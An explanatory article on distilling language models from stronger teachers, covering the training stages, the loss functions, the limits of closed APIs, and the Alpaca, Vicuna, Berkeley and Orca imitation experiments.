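# Training on a stronger model's outputs: can imitation replace the capacity to build frontier AI?

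## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A developer can also distil a competitor's model by paying for access, sending it questions and training on the answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the same accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

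The accusations matter beyond the companies involved because frontier models, the most capable at a given date, normally come from a small number of organizations with a great deal of money, equipment and skilled staff. If a student model could acquire most of a frontier model's ability by training on its answers, a developer without those resources might come close to the frontier for roughly the price of the answers. Whether this is possible depends on what building a frontier model involves and which parts of that work a teacher's answers can replace.

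### The stages of building a frontier model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a current model's vocabulary contains a hundred thousand tokens or more. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually.

Before training a model, a developer needs computing power and text. The computing power comes from clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), which someone must pay for long before there is a product to sell, and then house, power, connect and maintain. Money is not always enough, because supply is short. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in the 2026 Interconnects newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that some organizations have more funding than they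 can spend on research computing for this reason. Text is easier to get, but engineers still have to collect it, remove low-quality and duplicate material, and decide how much of each kind to use.

Pretraining then teaches the model to predict the next token across all that text. The result, a base model, continues any passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions. According to *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, pretraining teaches language use, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world, and further "mid-training" adds particular domains such as code or medicine. A large run uses many processors together for weeks or months. Machines fail during the run, and the organization may discover a mistake in the data only after spending much of the budget, so it needs people who can keep the run going and who have the authority to stop it.

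Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer prompts. The developer collects prompts, attaches a good answer to each and trains the model to reproduce the answers. This takes far less computing than pretraining, and most of the work is in preparing the examples. Lambert estimates in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that public SFT datasets grew roughly a thousandfold, from about 10 million tokens for Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to about 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. He also judges that stronger models now write better answers than most human writers can provide at that scale, which is why almost all developers use a teacher model for this step. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that finding prompts is now often the hardest part.

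In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The developer needs tasks with checkable results, graders that the model cannot easily fool, and software that alternates between generating text and updating parameters across many machines. Generating the attempts uses most of the computing, and Lambert stresses in Interconnects that the model being trained has to generate them itself. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the post-training recipe of 2022 and 2023 as a single pipeline from SFT to RL, and write that large-scale RL became central to training with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

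Throughout the process, staff test each candidate model on benchmarks, look for erratic or dangerous behaviour, and decide whether to release, retrain or drop it. Other models can do much of the marking cheaply, but Lambert observes that people still have to write the benchmarks and establish the right answers. Staff also have to be willing to report that an expensive run has failed, and their managers have to be willing to listen.

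The common requirement is organizational capacity, which is the ability to recruit, fund, coordinate and keep together the people and equipment that a long technical project needs. This is different from knowing the method, much of which is public. A company can have the published method and the money and still lose its engineers halfway through, or leave large numbers of GPUs idle because nobody can get them to work together.

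### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The original, technical sense of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a paper on compressing large image and speech models into small ones. It starts from the observation that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone does not. A good image model shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and those proportions reflect how the model generalizes.

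A network first computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option $i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and brings up the small probabilities, which would otherwise hardly affect training. At $T=2$, for instance, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the student minimizes

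$$L = -\,T^2\sum_i q_i^{(T)}\log p_i^{(T)} \;-\; \lambda \log p_y^{(1)}$$

The sum is the cross-entropy between the two softened distributions. The term with the small weight $\lambda$ rewards the correct answer $y$ when the developer knows it. Softening shrinks the adjustments that training makes to the logits by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance when the experimenter changes the temperature.

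Cross-entropy is the sum of the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot alter, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student is from the teacher:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose that only three tokens, A, B and C, can come next. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the temperature is 1. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Training pushes each token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is 0.2 for A (a push up) and −0.1 for both B and C (a push down). A single set of teacher probabilities therefore gives the right direction and size of push for every token.

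The method worked well on small problems. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from ordinary labels alone, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one number in it, its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

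However, a better teacher does not always produce a better student, and how much a developer can gain from imitation depends partly on what it has already built. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes scaling experiments in which the teacher improved while the student's size and training budget stayed fixed. The student improved up to a point, then got worse as the teacher improved further.

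### Training on the teacher's text

A language model writes whole passages, and there are far too many possible passages for anyone to compare probabilities over all of them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, got round this in machine translation. They had the teacher translate the training set, kept a high-probability translation of each sentence, and trained the student on those translations as if they were the reference. The present-day version is simply SFT with a model as the author of the answers. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is

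$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student with parameters $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is high wherever the student thought the teacher's actual next token unlikely. The teacher's probabilities appear nowhere in the formula. A file of questions and answers is enough, and the same code would train on answers by people.

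This convenience means the student gets less information. In the three-token case, it now sees only one token, sampled from the teacher's probabilities, and training treats that token as if its probability were 1. This pushes the student's logits as follows.

| What the student sees | How often | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's three probabilities | always | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
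| Only that the teacher wrote A | 70% | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Only that the teacher wrote B | 20% | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Only that the teacher wrote C | 10% | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Three times in ten, the update lowers the probability of A, which the student already sets too low. Over many draws the updates average +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so training on text leads towards the same target as training on the teacher's probabilities. But the update to A from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.46, more than twice the correction it estimates. Reducing the error to a tenth of the correction would take about 525 draws from the same point in the same text, and a training set usually contains one. Similar contexts recur across millions of examples, which lets the student recover part of the lost information, but this requires a lot of text.

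A test by Thinking Machines probably shows the effect of this noise. Its researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, which contained nothing new for it to learn, and it became worse at following instructions. They suggest that each finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and that these small errors build up.

### Scoring the student's own text

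Learning from finished answers also leaves the student poorly prepared for its own mistakes. It practises only on passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it faces a situation absent from its training and is then more likely to make another. In an older analysis of imitation in robots and games, an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a total error of up to order $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps, compared with order $\epsilon L$ when the expert also corrects the learner in situations the learner reaches itself. Lambert warns that this is an analogy for language models, not a guarantee, though a worrying one because answers can be thousands of tokens long.

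On-policy distillation applies the remedy. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. The student writes an answer, the teacher reads it and computes the probability it would itself have given to each token, and training then raises the tokens that the teacher rates above the student's own estimate and lowers the rest. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

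The expectation is over answers that the student writes, and the student's distribution comes first in the divergence, so the correction falls on the answers the student tends to write. In the three-token case, the student gets a score of ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, for writing A, −0.41 for B and −0.69 for C. The average of these scores, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.092, so the divergence in this direction is 0.092 nats.

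Thinking Machines compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move the novice makes. On-policy distillation can also use much less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model that had already been trained on a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800.

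That tenfold saving assumes that a teacher exists. Thinking Machines attributes it to RL spending most of its computing on searching for strategies that work, while a student needs to learn only the strategy found by a search that someone has already run. The same researchers consider pretraining very difficult to distil. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics a teacher's continuations become less accurate as the flawed text it has to continue gets longer. Because the teacher scores individual tokens, it and the student often have to divide text into the same tokens. Several developers now use the technique to merge their own specialist models into one.

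### What a closed API gives away

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published, and read any of the probabilities it computes. A closed model stays on its owner's computers. Customers' software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API) and receives only what the owner chooses to return.

For the two methods that use probabilities, that is rarely enough. A full comparison needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but practitioners use fewer tokens. The experiments in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) used only the 16 that the student ranked highest. OpenAI's API can return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. But these are for text that OpenAI's model has written,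 whereas on-policy distillation needs them for the student's text. OpenAI also warns that support for such options varies among its reasoning models. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, listed the option as unsupported for reasoning models in documentation from the time of o3 and o4-mini. Lambert writes in Interconnects that technical distillation is "not actually possible" through an API, which slightly overstates the case for older chat models but seems right for the models most worth copying.

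Companies also withhold their models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that current models write out before they answer. A student model learns much more from this working than from the answer alone. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Thinking*, rules out access to the raw trace under any setting. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models provide it only on request. Customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so that they can send it back with their next request, and they pay for every hidden token. Some of these newer models may also refuse to spell out their reasoning in the answer. Lambert believes that serious copiers work around these limits and get the traces anyway, since answers without them would be very hard to train on.

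A closed model provides only text, so developers train on its outputs with SFT. *SODA* (2026), a paper on copying from closed models, describes this as the standard method for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers have also found ways to use a text-only teacher to train the student on its own outputs. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a second model is trained to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student is rewarded when its answers are classified as the teacher's. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the closed teacher gives written corrections to the student's attempts. Both methods require RL on the student, so they suit developers that can already run it.

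When a news report says one company "distilled" another's model, it nearly always means that the company collected the model's answers and fine-tuned its own model on them. Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data", which fits the wider practice better because developers also use strong models to write prompts, clean up existing text and grade other models' work.

### Saving effort and replacing an organization

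Whether imitation can replace the capacity to build frontier AI is two questions, and the public argument often runs them together.

Copying probably saves money and time for an organization that could do the work without it. Lambert points out that an API lets a laboratory rent computing power by the request instead of spending a fortune on a cluster, and that a Chinese laboratory short of processors can arrange API access far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of processors. How much copying saves is harder to say, and Lambert doubts that it was crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieved after pretraining.

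The other question is whether copying makes up for the lack of such an organization. Purchased answers go into SFT and mid-training. An open-weight base model can also spare a newcomer the pretraining, which saves more than the answers do and requires no copying. The newcomer still has to do RL, testing and the long work of getting the pieces to work together. Lambert describes a first set of SFT data as the start of "a long, strenuous process". If a strong laboratory copies and does well, that is evidence only about how much copying saves. Showing that copying can replace an organization would require a developer that started weak, came near the frontier, and got there because of what it copied.

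## Alpaca and Vicuna: cheap imitations of ChatGPT and how they fared under test

A Stanford group built Alpaca for less than $600 and released it in March 2023. Members of the group preferred its answers about as often as those of a commercial OpenAI model. Later that month, a second academic group announced Vicuna and rated it at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In May, researchers at Berkeley tested models of this kind on questions with known answers and found that they resembled ChatGPT mostly in style.

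All of these models are long obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because academics published their recipes and costs. This makes it possible to separate what the teacher contributed from what the students' developers got elsewhere, which is much harder in the later disputes between companies.

### Alpaca's recipe

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, name two obstacles to training an instruction-following model on an academic budget: finding a strong pretrained model and good examples to train it on. Meta had just removed the first obstacle by releasing LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. The Stanford group used the smallest, LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

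They generated the examples with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series and a close relative of ChatGPT. The model answered tens of thousands of varied prompts and wrote nearly all of them itself, using a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced in *Self-Instruct* (2022). The method starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people, each with an instruction and one worked example. In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two by the model, and shows them to the model as a pattern to continue. The model writes new instructions, then an input for each where the task needs one, and then an answer. A filter removes instructions that share too much wording with existing ones, along with tasks a text model cannot do, such as describing a picture. The remaining tasks go into the pool for the next round.

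In the original experiment, Wang, Kordi and their co-workers had GPT-3 write 52,445 instructions and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, so it had no stronger model as a teacher. On 119 unfamiliar tasks its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human-written examples. It improved this much even though only 54% of the 200 training examples that one of the researchers checked were valid throughout. Before this training GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, and the examples evidently taught it the form of an answer. A model can therefore get much better at following instructions without acquiring any ability from a teacher, which makes the gains of all later imitations harder to interpret.

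Taori and his co-workers simplified the procedure and replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 instructions and answers. Supervised fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 processors, or 24 GPU-hours, and would have cost less than $100 from most cloud providers. According to the Vicuna team's comparison of the models, pretraining LLaMA 7B took 82,000 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times as much. The famous $600 covered only the last and cheapest stage, because Meta had already done the pretraining.

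In a blind test, the five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The prompts came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set and covered topics such as emails, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues write that they were "quite surprised" by this, and they concede that the test was limited in scale and diversity. With only 179 comparisons, the result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The prompts were also fairly easy. The Vicuna team later remarked that leading chatbots answer this set so well that people have trouble telling them apart.

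The Stanford group did notice that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974. Comparing which model writes the nicer email would not reveal much about such errors.

The group put a demonstration online, with a content filter and a hidden watermark in the outputs, and later took it down. They cited hosting costs and the inadequate filter, and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. They had ruled out commercial use from the start because LLaMA's licence did not allow it, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and the group had not built adequate safety measures. But they had already published the recipe and the data, so anyone with a LLaMA model could repeat the work.

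### Vicuna and the 90% claim

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on 30 March. LMSYS was an academic group with members at Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, San Diego and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It used ChatGPT itself as the teacher and got the answers for free, by collecting about 70,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats with ChatGPT. It then fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on them. Real users had written the prompts, often over several turns, so the data was closer to what people ask than Alpaca's was. Fine-tuning took one day on eight A100 processors and cost about $300. Pretraining LLaMA 13B had taken 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as much GPU time.

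GPT-4, another OpenAI model, judged the answers behind the 90% figure. It also wrote the 80 test questions, ten in each of eight categories. For each question, LMSYS showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers and had it score both out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

The percentage is less impressive beside the other totals. LLaMA 13B, which had no fine-tuning and often failed to follow instructions, still got 513 points when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna, or 74% of ChatGPT's total. A model's score also depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna got 694 points against LLaMA and 638 against ChatGPT.

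LMSYS was open about much of this. It called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to the headline, and warned in the text that GPT-4 was not very good at marking mathematics and code. But the number spread more widely than the footnote. According to the Berkeley researchers who tested these models that May, such claims led many people in the technology industry to believe that the leading AI companies would soon have no advantage over free models.

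Some of the same team then tested GPT-4's reliability as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both had a clear preference, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. It was therefore a fair substitute for human preferences, but it could be poor at judging correctness. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 mathematics cases, including elementary problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3. The team's new comparisons also showed that Vicuna was much weaker in mathematics than in the humanities. Against a range of other models, it won 47.5% of the time in the humanities, not far behind the 53.8% of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In mathematics it won 18.0% of the time, compared with 63.8%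 for GPT-3.5.

### The Berkeley experiments

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, who had earlier built an imitation chatbot called Koala, set out to measure what imitation adds. They trained a series of ChatGPT imitators, varying the base model and the amount of imitation data separately. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

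Like LMSYS, they took most of their data from existing material on the web. After removing duplicates and non-English ones, they had about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers. The data included requests for code, brainstorming, summaries and fiction.

About 70 crowd workers then compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair. The researchers also ran standard benchmarks: MMLU, with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts found in Wikipedia; and HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short computer programs.

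The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but on the benchmarks, the models trained on the broad mixture did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. After the training, the share of Natural Questions answered correctly fell from 20% to 15% for LLaMA 13B and from 17% to 10% for the smaller LLaMA, while ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

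With more training data, the crowd's ratings rose at first but soon levelled off, GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat, and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. By contrast, a larger base model raised both kinds of rating and all the benchmark scores. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the smallest base model was a GPT-2 model from 2019 that differed from LLaMA in more than size. Gudibande and colleagues say they use size as a stand-in for quality.

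The researchers attributed this to ChatGPT having learned far more from the web than LLaMA, a difference that a little fine-tuning could not make up. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, nearly 7,000 times as many as the largest imitation set contained. In their view, a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. A developer starting from a base like LLaMA 13B would need an enormous and very diverse collection of answers, closer in scale to pretraining data, to match ChatGPT broadly. The researchers doubted this was worth attempting and recommended building better base models.

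They also list reasons why they might be wrong. OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. They used the teacher only for answers to copy, when it could also have graded the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and they collected their prompts in simple ways. The peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds a benchmark of school mathematics and finds much the same pattern, but its wording is milder. The first abstract calls imitation "a false promise", while the second says it is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output but falls short in other respects.

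### Style and capability

The difference between copying style and copying capability helps explain why the crowd's ratings disagreed with the benchmark results. A student model has copied its teacher's style when its answers are similar in length, layout, tone and choice of words. It has copied capability when it can correctly answer new questions that its base model would have got wrong. Training on the teacher's text rewards both, but style is much easier to learn because nearly every example shows how the teacher sets out an answer, while a particular fact may appear only once in the whole collection or not at all.

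Gudibande and colleagues measured the style directly by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's. To set a practical upper limit on similarity, they also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set it gave to the same prompts.

| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 80M | After 150M | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list where ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
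| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

By the end, the imitation model's outputs resembled ChatGPT's in style almost as closely as ChatGPT's outputs resembled one another. The model had fully adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone after the first 20 million tokens, but it had not gained the knowledge to justify it.

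One example in the paper shows how hard the raters' task was. Someone asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT gives a short overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, mostly correct. The imitator's answer follows the same format but is wrong throughout. It describes REINFORCE as having a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker paid about $15 an hour, with no background in the subject, is unlikely to catch this and has little reason to spend twenty minutes looking it up. The researchers had also removed the prompts about code, because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. This was sensible, but it excluded one of the subjects where the imitators were weakest.

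Imitation may even make a model less reliable. If the teacher's answer confidently states a fact that the student never learned, training pushes the student to state it anyway. Gudibande and colleagues repeat a warning from several other researchers that this teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Student models pick up some useful behaviour along with the style. As the imitation data grew, the Berkeley models produced less toxic text and began to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had put considerable work into that behaviour, which the Berkeley developers didn't have to repeat.

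### Why copying one narrow task worked

The Berkeley group had much more success imitating ChatGPT on a single task. They took ten question-and-answer pairs in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, such as who sang a song or when a film came out. They showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. Training on these raised LLaMA 13B's score on the benchmark from 20% to 27%, closing seven of the eleven points between it and ChatGPT. LLaMA 7B rose from 17% to 22%. The broad mixture, with more than ten times as many examples, had lowered both models' scores.

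Part of the reason is that 6,000 examples thoroughly cover the one behaviour a narrow task needs, while a mixed collection may contain only a few examples of each of the thousands of behaviours a general assistant needs. But coverage cannot explain everything, because 6,000 trivia questions will not contain the answers to many of the test questions. The student was probably learning mostly to retrieve facts from LLaMA's pretraining and state them in a few words. This fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning draws out knowledge a model already has.

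It also suggests that the benchmarks were a little unfair to the broad imitators. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a chatty paragraph can fail even when it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to this kind of tension between conversational training data and the tests. The imitators' style led the crowd to overrate them, but it may also have made their benchmark scores understate what they knew. They probably knew about as much as LLaMA did.

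This was good news for someone who wanted a model for one well-defined job. The same group thought that companies that had only fine-tuned a widely available base model on private data were fairly easy to copy, but that companies with a much better base model were not.

### The dispute over more data

Zheng and his co-workers, however, found that additional imitation data could be useful. They trained LLaMA 7B on different amounts of ShareGPT conversation. Training on only 3,000 selected conversations raised GPT-4's mark for the model from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten, but raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. With the full set of 370 million tokens, the mark was hardly higher, at 6.00, but the MMLU score reached 47.1. The larger model's MMLU score rose from 47.0 to 52.1, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5.

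The result from Zheng and colleagues supports the distinction between style and capability better than almost anything in the Berkeley paper, because the model had learned the style after 3,000 conversations and didn't improve on it with more. It also contradicts the Berkeley finding that the rest of the data adds nothing. The two groups used the same family of base models and similar conversations, but Zheng and colleagues trained on more than twice as many tokens, and their training settings may have differed in ways that matter. It is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

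In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) ran the widest comparison of the period. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of a dozen datasets and tested all the resulting models the same way. The table shows the most informative results. Its last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Several languages (TyDiQA) | Code (HumanEval) | Preferred by GPT-4 |
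|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Alpaca's data | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Worked reasoning by people | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 67.9 | 76.0 | 51.9 | 88.4 | 83.6 |

Training on Alpaca's data lowered scores in mathematics and in languages other than English. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to text-davinci-003, which had generated the data, about one time in five. The Stanford students who built Alpaca had rated their own model about equal to text-davinci-003, even though they used a smaller base model. Training on ShareGPT data improved scores in knowledge, mathematics and code, though in mathematics it closed only a fifth of the gap to ChatGPT.

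The model in the worked-reasoning row was trained on examples written by people, which go through the steps of a solution before giving the answer. It was far better at school mathematics than either imitator of OpenAI's models, yet GPT-4 almost never preferred its answers. Across the 13B models, GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different words in the answers. Wang and colleagues do not believe that GPT-4 was simply counting words, but they conclude that such ratings can hide differences in ability.

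That bias now varies more from one judge model to another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length in 21 newer judge models on one standard set of questions, though it warns against assuming the same elsewhere. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families still prefer padded answers, while Claude slightly prefers shorter ones.

Wang and colleagues reply directly to the Berkeley paper. They argue that because different datasets had such different effects, imitation data can bring significant gains if it covers a wide enough range of skills. They agree entirely with the Berkeley group about the importance of the base model. They fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of data. The average score was 22.2 for OPT and 26.2 for Pythia, two older models with comparatively little pretraining. It was 38.3 for LLaMA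 and 45.7 for LLaMA 2, which was pretrained on twice as much text as LLaMA. The same people did the same fine-tuning each time, so the difference came from the organizations that could afford pretraining, which for the two LLaMA models was Meta.

### Orca and training on explanations

In June 2023 a Microsoft team responded with a better imitation model. In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) accept most of the criticism, agreeing that small imitation models had learned the style of the models they copied but not the reasoning, and that poor evaluation had hidden this. They blamed the training data, which was a small and uniform set of rather shallow answers. They asked GPT-4 to explain its answers step by step and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the explanations.

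They also used far more data than the 52,000 answers Alpaca was trained on. According to *Microsoft Publishes Orca*, a post on the blog of the software company Weights & Biases, the prompts came from Flan, a large public collection of language tasks. ChatGPT answered 5 million of them and GPT-4 answered 1 million. The student model trained first on ChatGPT's answers, to prepare it for those of GPT-4, a stronger model that might otherwise have been too far ahead of it. Collecting the answers took about five weeks.

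Orca more than doubled Vicuna 13B's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and matched ChatGPT's. On AGIEval, a set of exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, it scored 42% higher than Vicuna and, with the best introductory instructions, came within four points of ChatGPT. It still trailed GPT-4, the frontier model at the time.

Weights & Biases report that Vicuna kept only 64% of ChatGPT's performance on the exams and 48% on the harder benchmarks, far below its 92%. With GPT-4 as the judge, Orca reached 95% of ChatGPT's quality and was only about ten points ahead of Vicuna, but the two models differed by a factor of two on hard reasoning.

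Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student, matched ChatGPT on at least one difficult benchmark, which is surprising given the Berkeley paper's title. It is less clear whether Orca refutes the paper's findings. Gudibande and colleagues had said that imitators fail on tasks with little support in their training data, and that broad success would need a huge and varied collection, which Microsoft's team then gathered. Flan's tasks come from academic datasets and probably resemble the benchmarks more than ShareGPT's conversations do. The team also changed the kind of answer, the number of answers and the mix of tasks all at once, so the headline scores do not show how much the explanations alone contributed.

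Orca also came from a strong organization, Microsoft. The team collected its millions of answers through the company's own service for OpenAI's models. It later built Orca 2, which learned to choose different strategies for different tasks. Microsoft says Orca 2 matches or beats models five to ten times its size on complex reasoning.

### What reasoning models changed

Later work supported Orca's main idea. In 2025 several developers trained students on the long written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek's R1, and the students improved on the kinds of problems where the early imitators had failed. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six of R1's students with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. Average accuracy on their reasoning tasks was 90.0% for the students and 85.7% for the instruction-tuned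 models. These results contradicted the broad reading of the Berkeley result, that fine-tuning on a stronger model's text teaches a student the stronger model's style but doesn't improve its problem-solving. They also contradicted the expectation that a real gain would require imitation data on roughly the scale of pretraining.

The advice about base models held up. In the same comparison, the largest ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 95.3% with no help from R1, better than four of the six students. The belief that fine-tuning brings out what a base model already has also held up. It may help explain why worked solutions were so effective once developers had stronger base models to train on them.

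Student models still copy style readily, but they now copy the style of the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the base model, Qwen3-8B, backtracked on its own reasoning at least once in every solution. The researchers then trained it on 40,000 solutions by Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. Only 10.6% of those solutions contained any backtracking, and after training, the student backtracked in 12.6% of its own.

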